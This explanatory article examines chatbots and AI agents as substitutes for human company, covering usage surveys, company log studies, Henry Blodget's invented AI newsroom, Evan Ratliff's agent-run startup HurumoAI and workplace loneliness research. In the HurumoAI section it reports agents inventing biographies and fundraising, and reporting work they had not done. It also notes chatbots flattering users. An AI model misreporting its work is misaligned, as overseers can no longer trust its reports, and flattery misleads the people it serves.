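# Generative AI as a substitute for human company

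## What counts as using a chatbot in place of a person, and how common is it?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Since about 2022, the leading chatbots have run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore reply fluently on almost any subject. Most people use chatbots to get information, a draft or help with homework, but some want company or want to talk through a quarrel or a bad day. An AI companion is any chatbot that a person uses for company or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that use. Critics worry that such use draws people away from one another, while defenders say it helps people who would otherwise have no one. They could both be right about different people, so it matters how often a chatbot takes the place of a person.

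Some AI companions are companion apps, which companies build and sell for companionship or role-play. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI among them. People have also formed companion-like relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers did not design as companions. Either kind of chatbot may play an invented persona, which has a name and a personality but is not based on a real person, or imitate how a particular person, living or dead, writes or speaks. A single app may offer both. Character.AI users can talk to anime figures, fictional personas and celebrities, according to slides by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology.

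Programs of this kind go back to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and turning the sentence back as a question. For decades afterwards, most chatbots ran on similar hand-written rules. Microsoft released Xiaoice, a chatbot for long friendly conversation, in China in 2014. Replika followed in 2017 and gave each user a private companion to name and shape. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier made a chatbot from a dead friend's messages. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and ChatGPT in November of that year. Both use large language models, which allow anyone with a phone to get a coherent answer on nearly any subject at any hour.

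### Would the user have turned to a person?

Substitution means using an AI for something the user would otherwise have sought from a person. To decide whether a conversation with a chatbot is substitution, one has to ask whether the user would have turned to a person, and to whom, if no chatbot had been available.

Suppose a woman lies awake at midnight, expecting to lose her job in the morning, and tells a chatbot about her worry. If she would otherwise have called a friend, the chatbot has replaced that conversation, which is substitution. If she also calls the friend and they talk for as long as usual, the chatbot is a supplement, meaning that she uses it in addition to human contact, which stays the same or grows. If there is nobody she would have called at that hour, she would have spent the time alone, so the chatbot hasn't replaced any human contact.

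She could type exactly the same words in all three versions, so nobody could tell from the transcript which version it belongs to. This problem affects most of the statistics on the subject.

Who she would have turned to also matters. A chatbot might take the place of a close friend, a therapist, a helpline volunteer or a stranger on a forum, and these are different losses, some perhaps not great. If she would otherwise have written in a diary or used a search engine, the chatbot isn't replacing a person.

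The answer can also depend on the length of time considered. In the version in which she would have stared at the ceiling, she might still have told her sister on Saturday. If the midnight conversation eases her worry and she then says nothing to her sister, the chatbot did replace a person, but days later. Having found the words once, though, she may find it easier to tell her sister. Someone who has confided mainly in a chatbot for two years may have nobody to call at midnight, so tonight's conversation replaces silence, but the earlier ones may have helped cause that silence. A tally of single conversations would count that person as a case of no substitution.

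Real cases are seldom as clear as the invented one. KEYT, a Californian television station, quoted a young woman who had fought with her best friend and turned to an AI because she did not want her other friends to take sides. She could have told one of those friends, but it is unclear from her account whether she would have done so or kept the quarrel to herself. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and calls the persona she talks to there her husband, had spent years looking for what she needed from the people in her life without finding it, according to Axios. By that account, the app filled a gap more than it replaced anyone.

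### Loneliness, isolation and kinds of evidence

Loneliness, the word Kay uses, is the painful feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants. Social isolation is having little actual contact with other people, regardless of how one feels about it. A student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely, and a widower who sees two people a week can be content. An AI companion might ease loneliness while leaving isolation unchanged or even deepening it, so evidence about its effect on one does not establish its effect on the other.

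Three types of study supply most of the evidence:

- In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question each person once, and learn how common something is and what tends to go with it, but not what causes what.
- In a longitudinal study, they measure the same people more than once, and can see which change came first, though something else, such as a bereavement, may lie behind both. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), researchers followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months.
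- In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which condition, so researchers can put a later difference in outcomes down to the condition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the rest for one, by random assignment.

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from under 10% to nearly 80%. Almost all of them come from cross-sectional surveys, and much of the variation is due to differences in what the researchers asked.

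### Children and young people

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published an online survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Matthew Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, gives it as 15,925. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also describes the 33% as those who "had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone who chatted with a fictional character twice out of boredom has used a companion but would not ordinarily be said to have one.

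About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used an AI companion. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship used a companion, they would make up only about 21% of companion users, so at least about 79% of users had a strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot determine whether loneliness leads to the use, the use affects social life, or other circumstances explain both. Most did not rate the relationship highly. Medium was the most common rating in most countries, although almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

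Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries and got a result similar to Gallup's. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives.

The fullest figures for the United States come from Common Sense Media (2025), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The questionnaire described AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% had used one at least once. That is more than double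 Gallup's 33%, even though Gallup found young Americans among the least interested in AI of all its respondents, so the difference probably lies more in the questions than in the countries. The 72% includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, for any reason. About one teenager in three had used one for social interaction and relationships, including emotional support, friendship, romance and conversation practice.

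The organisation then surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, this time about AI of every kind. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% had ever used or interacted with AI and 67% had used a chatbot. Of the AI users, 37% had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all the children. The share was 48% among users aged 16 and 17 and 29% among those aged 9 to 12. Only 5% of AI users talked about their feelings to it every day and another 8% every week, while the largest group, 14%, did so less than once a month. Among children who felt lonely often or sometimes, 45% had talked to AI about their feelings or problems, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

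A separate Common Sense Media census asked 1,211 children in the same age range about using AI chatbots in their free time. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), published in October, reported that 65% had ever done so. Among children aged 9 to 12, the figure was nearly half, compared with 58% in the March survey, which also counted use at school. The October results showed little sign of enthusiasm, with only 11% of teenage users enjoying AI "a lot" and 4% of the young people naming ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

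At the other extreme, the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds of them, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), used chatbots both for schoolwork and "as companions, or when they are stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed". That description covers many different uses. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old whom NPR interviewed, asks a chatbot to prioritize her tasks when she is overwhelmed by them. Arjun Sharda, 15, kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. Both might answer yes to a question about using AI when overwhelmed or anxious, but only Sharda was seeking anything like reassurance.

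Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes how a research team tested its questions with young people and found that many rejected the term "AI companion" because it carried a stigma, while "AI character" suited the range of things they did. A survey about "AI companions" may therefore miss people whom a survey about "AI characters" would count.

### Adults

Surveys of adults also show that fewer people become attached to chatbots than try them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. In May 2026, the center surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 of these people, whom it calls "AI companion users". Its report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that half used AI to talk through personal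 problems or feelings, 53% used it to get advice on difficult situations with other people, 39% had told it things they would not tell other people, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend.

Headlines often omit which group such figures describe. The 31% are a share of the 27%, so about 8% of American adults online regard a chatbot as a friend, which is still a large number of people. Among those who confide in AI, 59% would rather talk with friends or family, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*.

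Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher, found a much higher rate of experience and a similar rate of attachment. Axios reported that in his survey of people in the United States and Britain, nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Yet under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. For romance, The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that one American in five has interacted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner, again counting anyone who has done so once.

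YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia shows people are using chatbots* (2026) found that 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. This use grew while the share of Australians who felt lonely fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026. In Gallup's sample, by contrast, AI friendship and loneliness went together. Neither pattern establishes whether one causes the other.

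### What the companies' records show

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations instead of relying on people's memory or candour, and their figures are much lower. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, looked for "affective conversations", which it defines as personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological need: interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or sexual and romantic role-play. It drew a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, according to its methods appendix. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that 2.9% of conversations were affective and less than 0.5% were companionship or role-play.

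About 6% of the one million conversations in a later Anthropic analysis sought personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 2.9% because it measures a different category. Health and wellness made up 27% of the advice, careers 26% and personal finance 11%. Relationships accounted for 12%, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

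The best-known figures for ChatGPT come from a 2025 study in which researchers classified more than 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Zhao and colleagues still cited the 1.9% figure in November 2026 as evidence that social uses are a small part of the whole. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* categorizes the same activity differently, putting 11% of usage under "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

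Only 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that comes to 47.5 million daily.

### Why the two kinds of figure differ

How can a third of young people have used AI as a companion when companionship barely appears in the logs? Mostly because surveys count people and logs count conversations or messages. If all users are equally talkative, then

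share of conversations = share of users who ever seek company × the fraction of their own conversations in which they do so.

Imagine 1,000 users of a general-purpose assistant who each have 100 conversations in a year, 100,000 in all. Here are three ways in which 1,500 of those conversations could be about company or support:

| Who seeks company, and how often | "Ever used it that way", in a survey | Share of conversations, in the logs |
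|---|---|---|
| 300 people, 5 times each | 30% | 1.5% |
| 15 people, all 100 times | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 290 people twice each, and 10 people 92 times each | 30% | 1.5% |

So a survey figure of 30% and a log figure of 1.5% can both be correct. The log figure can be the same whether many people occasionally use a chatbot for companionship or a few use it for little else. A survey question about whether people have "ever" done so doesn't distinguish people in the first row of the table from those in the last. In the last row, ten people in a thousand account for most of the companionship conversations. They matter most if the worry is heavy dependence, but neither figure shows how large this group is.

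Real figures fit the formula without strain. If 27% of users sought emotional or social contact, as in the Elon survey, and 2.9% of conversations were affective, as in Anthropic's first analysis, then such users would be spending about one conversation in nine that way. (The populations and the definitions differ, so this is a check on plausibility and no more.)

Part of the gap has other causes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures come from general-purpose assistants and leave out apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for company. Survey respondents may report use over their whole lives, while log studies sample conversations from a limited period. The figures also depend on how each conversation is classified. The woman who wrote at midnight about a meeting with her manager wanted somebody to tell, but a classifier could reasonably file her conversation under career advice.

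### What comes closest to measuring substitution

Almost none of these figures measures substitution itself. Survey respondents who have used AI as a companion may have done so instead of talking to a friend, in addition to it, or when they would otherwise have had no company. A conversation in a log could also be any of the three. Gault quotes Gallup's researchers as saying that their patterns "do not establish whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships". Some figures that sound like evidence of substitution even suggest something else. For example, 39% of Elon's companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. If that answer is taken literally, they would otherwise have kept those things to themselves.

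In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, about a third of the teenagers who had used AI companions said they had chosen to discuss important or serious matters with one instead of with real people. That is roughly a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed. The question is explicitly about replacement, but teenagers could answer yes if they had done this only once, and their answers depend on their own guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

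In March 2026 Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first: a trusted adult, a friend, an AI chatbot, someone else or no one. For feelings or personal problems, 56% chose an adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Roughly 32% had ever discussed their feelings with AI, which suggests that a chatbot is not the first choice for most of those who have. Children who were already doing badly were more likely to choose one. A chatbot was the first choice of 14% of those who often felt lonely, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never did, and of 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10. These are stated preferences, and children may act differently in practice, such as late at night when a trusted adult is asleep.

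The children were more likely to turn to a chatbot first for practical questions. 12% did so for questions about health or their bodies, and 23% for help with schoolwork, rising to 38% among those aged 16 and 17. If substitution is common anywhere, it may be in ordinary requests like these, which most people wouldn't consider companionship.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues supports that guess. It tests the counterfactual more directly than any survey, because taking the chatbot away lets researchers see where people go without it. For 84.4% of participants, the most frequent use of AI was productivity, not company. In written answers, participants said that during the days without AI they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising than the control group did. The researchers did not establish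 what share of the missing conversations would have gone to a person, so the trial does not provide a rate of substitution. Still, a count of AI companions, however well worded, would leave out some of the substitution, and people who use AI mainly for work may well be using it in place of a colleague.

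## What happens when AI takes the place of colleagues?

Colleagues help one another with work by providing answers, drafts and second opinions. They also keep one another company by having lunch together, gossiping and noticing when somebody is in a bad mood. An engineer who walks to the next desk to ask about an error message gets the fix, and perhaps ten minutes of talk about her colleague's new baby. If she asks a chatbot instead, it replaces her colleague's help with the error, but the conversation doesn't happen and nothing replaces it.

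An AI can therefore leave people with less company at work even if nobody turns to it for company. Conversely, a person can give a chatbot a name, a face and a job title and enjoy having it around, even if it does nothing more than an ordinary text box could.

### An invented newsroom

Henry Blodget co-founded the news site Business Insider in 2007 and stepped down as its chief executive in 2023, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Business Insider’ Co-Founder Creates AI Employee*. Early in 2025 he started Regenerator, a newsletter about innovation, and announced that "our staff is just me" (Roush, 2025, *Business Insider founder Blodget is starting Regenerator*). Blodget wrote that he was terrified the future was leaving him and his publication behind. In April, at a coffee shop in Brooklyn, he had ChatGPT invent four colleagues for a "native-AI newsroom", one that uses AI from the start.

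Henry Blodget made one ChatGPT persona, Tess Ellery, his president and managing editor. Sierra would cover technology, Dr. Casey economics, and Leo Barnes a bit of everything. When Blodget asked Tess for a first impression of Leo, the reply described Leo walking into the virtual newsroom with a coffee in one hand. Within minutes, Blodget had decided that Tess was "one of the most knowledgeable and energetic colleagues" he had ever had. Defector's *Henry Blodget Invents, Hires, Sexually Harasses, Blogs About Nonexistent AI Subordinate* quotes the passage at length.

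Blodget later recalled that ChatGPT then offered to make portraits and biographies, and that he accepted because he hadn't known it could. The portrait of Tess showed an attractive woman. 404 Media's *Business Insider Founder Creates AI Exec For His New Newsroom* reports that he would not have remarked on a real colleague's looks, but wanted to find out whether the same rules applied to AI colleagues. He told Tess that she looked great, and added in the same message that the remark might be inappropriate and that if it made her uncomfortable, he apologised and would not repeat it.

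The reply in Tess's name was that Blodget's remark didn't annoy her at all and that he had spoken "with grace and respect". Victor Tangermann quotes the rest of it in *Investor Creates AI Employee, Immediately Sexually Harasses It*, including a closing promise that they would do great things together. Blodget wrote that he was relieved, that he regretted the remark, which would have been unprofessional in a human office, and that he had given himself a talking-to as his own head of human resources.

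He published all this on 21 April 2025, according to The Daily Dot's *Former media exec uses AI to innovate new #MeToo violations* (2025). He told readers that three days into the experiment, he felt as if he and Tess had worked together for years. The reaction was so hostile that he closed the comments.

Some critics called the exchange sexual harassment. Others objected that nobody was there, including a reader who accused Blodget of "playing make believe with dolls and calling it a company". These complaints are hard to reconcile, because if nobody was there, nobody suffered harassment. Tangermann, however, took the episode as a sign of how widespread the harassment of real women at work still is, an argument that doesn't depend on Tess having been harmed. He also recalled reports of Replika users who verbally abused the AI girlfriends they had created. Nick Miller, a writer at the Guardian,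 offered the milder explanation that Blodget was "getting overexcited by a computer program that's designed to flatter him".

Miller's point also limits what Blodget could learn from the reply. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a gracious answer was likely whether or not the remark would have bothered a person. A human subordinate who needs her job might also say she didn't mind, but she could later complain to someone else or leave.

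In November 2025 Blodget gave his account to the journalist Evan Ratliff in *This is Law* (2025), an episode of the podcast Shell Game. He said that he knew such comments were wrong in an office and did not make them to human colleagues. At the time he had found the exchange "really cool" and hoped that it would entertain people. Before publishing the post, he had shown it to a human HR adviser and asked what she would do. She suggested that somebody meet privately with ChatGPT and ask how it felt about the interaction. It is hard to tell from his account whether she was serious.

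Blodget has since stopped using personas. He told Ratliff that if the aim is to produce an article or prepare for an interview, "there's actually no reason to create human persona". TWiT's *Surviving the AI Shakeup in Media*, an AI-written summary of another podcast interview with him, reports that the invented staff offered little of value and he now writes everything himself, using AI to check facts and give feedback.

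Tess probably didn't take anybody's place. Blodget had no staff to displace, and he wrote that he would need actual humans if the newsroom were to grow. Without the four personas, he would most likely have spent the afternoon alone. They would have been substitutes for a human colleague if they had discouraged him from hiring one, but he soon gave them up.

### A company with one human in it

Companies that sell AI workers often give them names and voices, although the software doesn't need either. Flo Crivello, the founder of the agent company Lindy, has an agent he calls his chief of staff, which speaks with a woman's voice. In a recording that Shell Game replays, he phones it to ask what is on his calendar, and the answer includes meetings with the marketing team and three interviews with candidates. The agent was doing an assistant's work, but Crivello was about to spend much of the day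 with people.

Ratliff wanted to know what the work would be like without human colleagues. He told the podcast Masters of Scale that he had co-founded a media company, left it and sworn never to start another. Then, in 2025, he began to hear predictions of a billion-dollar startup with a single human employee. That June, he and Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who does AI research, began building a company called HurumoAI. Its other two co-founders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, and its three employees were AI agents, chatbots that can carry out tasks with some independence. They could make phone calls, send email, post in the office chat and write documents.

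In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff explained how these colleagues acquired personal histories. Each agent's memory was a text document. At first, Kyle's instructions contained little beyond a description of him as a startup type who was thinking of co-founding a company. When Ratliff phoned and asked Kyle to talk about himself, the language model produced a plausible biography with a Stanford education and jobs at two earlier startups. The conversation then went into the memory document, which the software consulted in later conversations, so Kyle repeated the biography, and each repetition reinforced it. The document grew to about 300 pages. In a test call, Kyle also announced that the company had raised $1.2 million. It had raised nothing, and Ratliff made a note to correct the memory.

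On Shell Game, Ratliff described being able to change any of his AI agents' records. He could delete the record of a pointless meeting or insert a summary of a performance review that had never taken place. He spent weeks choosing the agents' voices and picked Kyle's from hundreds of synthetic ones. A different voice could make Kyle sound like a man of another race or country without changing anything else about the agent. When Ratliff asked about Kyle's ethnicity, on the pretext of filling in a form, Kyle gave a vague mixture. When he pressed, Kyle said it was Irish and German on one side and Japanese and Filipino on the other.

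This power made Ratliff uneasy, and he consulted Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She asked why he had given the agents names when he could have called them after their skills. She said that people respond strongly to faces and voices, so he was tricking himself by giving software an identity. Blodget had reached much the same conclusion by trying it.

The agents' work was uneven. They wrote all the code for an app that browses the internet for people tempted to procrastinate, and thousands of people have used it. Kyle could find investors interested in AI, collect their addresses and email them a pitch in about fifteen minutes. But jobs that called for judgement over time, such as deciding which customer suggestions to act on, took more of Ratliff's time than if he had done them himself. The agents also reported work they hadn't done. He said in Scientific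 American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that he came to assume about 10% of what they told him was made up. When he took on a human intern, the agents supervised her badly, partly because they could give her a task one day and not remember it the next.

The AI agents could easily imitate company. When asked about the weekend, an agent would typically say it had gone hiking near San Francisco. A second agent would praise the trail, a third would join in, and each message prompted another. Unless Ratliff limited the number of replies, the agents kept chatting, with nobody there to enjoy it, until the account ran out of credit.

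Ratliff told Scientific American that this was "quite a lonely way to operate a business". He told Clearer Thinking that it could feel lonely but also normal, and that he didn't think he had gone far towards seeing the agents as companions or friends. In some ways he found them easier than human employees, because they had no personal problems and he didn't have to care how he treated them, though he called this kind of ease "not really healthy". He also said that managing agents had no emotional component, which seems inconsistent with his admission that he had yelled at them several times within six months for reporting things that had never happened. He had hardly yelled at another person in years, apart from occasionally at his children.

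### What two founders' accounts can support

Accounts like these show that such an arrangement is possible and what it is like. Ratliff, for example, can describe how Kyle came to claim a Stanford degree because he watched it happen. But the experiences of two media founders, who turned them into a post and a podcast, don't show how common such arrangements are or how most people would feel in them. Both founders also had a reason to pick out the strangest moments.

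Their accounts also do not establish what caused the feelings they describe. Ratliff had run a company with human employees before, so he had something to compare HurumoAI with. But he was the only person in the new company, and a founder working alone without any agents might be just as lonely, or more so. To separate the effect of the agents from the effect of working alone, a study would have to compare lone founders who use named agents with those who use a plain text box and those who use no AI.

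Several of Blodget's critics treated the post as evidence about his state of mind. Defector suggested that he might be lonelier than anyone had imagined possible. That is fair as satire, but nobody can diagnose loneliness from a blog post about a compliment, and the fear Blodget described was of missing a change in technology.

### Does working with AI make people lonelier?

Researchers began studying this before ChatGPT existed. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. It starts from a theory that people constantly but unconsciously monitor how much social contact they get, and act when it falls short. An AI system that offers advice and responds to what an employee does resembles a coworker closely enough to set off this monitoring. But it doesn't smile or show that it values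 the employee, so the employee feels deprived of contact. Tang and colleagues expected that the employee might seek people out, for example by helping coworkers more, or might feel lonely and withdraw, and then sleep badly and drink more after work.

The first study took place in the spring of 2021 at a biomedical company in Taiwan, where 166 engineers worked with AI systems to design and test equipment. In the first week, the engineers reported how often they worked with AI. In the second, they reported how lonely they felt and how much they wanted contact with others. In the third, a coworker rated how helpful each engineer had been, and a family member who lived with the engineer reported on the engineer's sleep and drinking.

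Engineers who worked more with AI were lonelier. The correlation was 0.24, so AI use accounted for about 6% of the variation in loneliness. These engineers also wanted more contact with other people, and those who wanted more contact gave more help to coworkers. But working with AI had almost no correlation with dealing with coworkers (−0.03), so the loneliness does not seem to come from displacement, in which time with an AI reduces contact with people. The researchers did not measure loneliness in the first week, so the lonelier engineers may have been the ones who already preferred to work with machines, or whose jobs required it.

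To test cause and effect, Tang and colleagues ran an experiment at a property company in Indonesia, where consultants used AI to match customers with homes and estimate prices. They randomly assigned consultants either to use AI as much as possible for three working days or to work without it, and 120 completed the study. The AI group ended up about 2.1 points lonelier than the other group and also wanted more contact with others. That is a surprisingly large gap for three days. Among the Taiwanese engineers, who had answered the same questions about loneliness, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.4 points.

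Neither group worked in its usual way, which may partly explain the gap. One had to use AI at every opportunity, and the other had to give it up and may have turned to colleagues instead. Using AI could have made the first group lonelier, giving it up could have made the second less lonely, or both. The consultants also knew which instructions they were following, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

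The effect was about 3.0 points among consultants high in attachment anxiety, a tendency to want close relationships and worry about being abandoned, and about 1.2 points among those low in it. In the Taiwanese study, attachment anxiety made no clear difference to the link between AI and loneliness.

The evidence about life outside work is weaker. Lonelier consultants slept worse, according to their families, as had lonelier engineers. But the researchers randomly assigned only AI use, not loneliness, so the link between loneliness and sleep is still a correlation, and bad sleep may have made some of the consultants feel lonely. Lonelier engineers in Taiwan also drank more alcohol, but the experiment in Indonesia found no reliable link between loneliness and drinking. Both studies required a family member at home to answer questions, which excluded everyone who lived alone.

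These results are now dated. The engineers and consultants used specialised tools for analysis and matching, and Tang and colleagues assumed that most AI could only respond to everyone in the same way. A current chatbot can ask how a presentation went and remember that its user was nervous about it, so it might satisfy some of the need for contact that the older systems left unmet.

A field experiment with newer AI offers some support for that. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, as they worked on real product development problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with another professional, and with or without generative AI. These four conditions let the researchers compare what a human partner adds with what an AI adds. The working paper covers 776 participants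 and the published version covers 791.

On this kind of task, professionals working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Participants who used AI also reported more positive emotions, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI can fill part of "the social and motivational role traditionally offered by human teammates".

The performance result is easier to accept than that reading of the emotions. People may feel better while using AI because they have some sense of working with a partner, or because a hard task is suddenly going well. A comparison with a tool that improved results just as much without holding a conversation would help to tell these explanations apart, but the experiment did not include one. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published on One Useful Thing, that teams provide better performance, shared expertise and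 social connections. Feeling good during a task is not a measure of social connection, which also depends on whether two people get to know each other and whether one would later ask the other for a favour.

The professionals' cheerfulness in this experiment doesn't contradict the loneliness of the consultants in Indonesia, either, because the two studies involved different AI and addressed different questions. Someone can enjoy a productive afternoon with a chatbot and later notice that she has hardly spoken to anyone.

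### Who still gets asked for help?

Much of the contact between colleagues starts with a question, and chatbots are good at answering questions. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Those surveyed estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. A prominent theme in the interviews was that employees now went to Claude first with questions they had once asked colleagues.

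One employee said that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude, but also that they ask far more questions than before, so it is hard to judge how many questions colleagues have lost. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If she now asks fifty questions and puts 85% of them to Claude, her colleagues still get seven or eight, which is a modest drop. If she asks only twenty, they get three. Employees also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, so colleagues cannot have lost that part of the work.

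Other interviewees did describe a loss. One now depended on the team 80% less, but still went to people for the remaining 20%, which was crucial. Another worked far more with Claude than with any colleague. Some were glad they no longer had to feel bad about taking up a coworker's time, while others missed needing people and being needed. About half said their teams worked together as before.

A senior engineer told the interviewers it was sad that junior people came with questions less often, although they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". In this account, the junior engineers are better off, at least as learners, but their use of the chatbot leaves the senior engineer missing the contact. A survey that asks people how their own use of AI affects them would not detect this. If this happens elsewhere, some of the loneliness that AI causes at work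 may affect people whose colleagues have stopped asking them questions.

Junior employees who bring questions to senior colleagues may learn more than the answers, such as which problems matter or who else to talk to, and the senior colleagues find out what the junior ones can do. One interviewee said Claude "can provide a lot of coaching to junior staff", but the study did not measure whether junior employees were missing any of these other benefits of mentoring.

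Anthropic is an unusual place to study this because its staff had early access to strong AI systems and the company sells the product it was asking them about. The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. However, pressure to please an employer should have made the answers more positive, so it doesn't explain why some staff regretted losing contact with colleagues. The staff were also using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are well behind the models of late 2026 that can carry out longer jobs without help.

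The pattern probably extends beyond one company, since the ChatGPT users who gave up AI in the trial by Zhao and colleagues said they took such requests to other people instead. Neither study followed workers long enough to show whether asking colleagues fewer questions leads to fewer friendships.

Fiona Fung leads engineering at Anthropic for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a related product called Cowork. By June 2026, she had said on a podcast that her team had begun to feel that the work "could start being a lonely experience" because everyone was spending so much time with their agents. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company responded with hackathons, where people build things together quickly, and with lunches where employees program in pairs and show each other how they use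 the tool.

Her account is one manager's impression of one team, and there are other reasons for low morale in the technology industry. Rogelberg counts about 120,000 layoffs in the industry from the start of 2026 to late June. At Meta, members of a 6,500-person AI division complained of menial tasks and minimal interaction with other employees, but their complaints were about how the company had organised their work, not how much they relied on agents.

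Fung considered both of her remedies successful, though she offered no measurements. She said she learns something every time she watches a colleague work. A company spokesperson told Rogelberg that pair programming used to be a way to get through a tough problem together and is now increasingly a way to see how somebody else uses the AI. The engineers need each other less to solve the problem, so the company has to arrange other reasons for them to sit down together.

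## Why do people grow attached to a program?

Henry Blodget warmed to Tess Ellery within days, and Joseph Weizenbaum saw something similar in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, yet after typing a few lines to it she asked him to leave the room. Neither Blodget nor the secretary mistook software for a person, so an explanation of attachment to chatbots has to cover people who know they are talking to a program.

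### Manners towards machines

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, reran psychologists' experiments on pairs of people, replacing one person with a computer. In one of the best known, people worked with a computer tutor and then rated it, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who used the same computer rated the tutor more kindly, much as they might soften a criticism to somebody's face. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) note that people can do this without realizing it. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued from many such results that people apply the same social rules to computers and television as they do to one another.

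People also respond to flattery from a computer. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people do a task with a computer that gave them either plain feedback, praise they believed, or praise they had been told had nothing to do with the quality of their work. Those in the last group still felt better about their performance and about the computer than people who got plain feedback, and about as good as those who believed the praise.

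Nass and Moon argued that people learn social rules, such as politeness and returning favours, so thoroughly that a few cues from a computer are enough to make them follow the rules without thinking about whether they apply. They rejected anthropomorphism (attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human) as an explanation.

These manners may be fading, at least towards desktop computers. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments for a 2023 paper, her participants did not treat the computer socially. She suggested that the effect may be limited to technology that is still new. If so, people's manners towards chatbots could fade too, although a chatbot gives many more social cues than a 1990s tutoring program with a few lines of fixed text.

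Anthropomorphism may still explain why some people go well beyond good manners. In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that it depends on three factors:

- **Knowledge of people.** Everyone knows more about being human than about being anything else, and draws on that knowledge to interpret whatever looks or behaves like a person. A fluent reply in the first person behaves very much like one.
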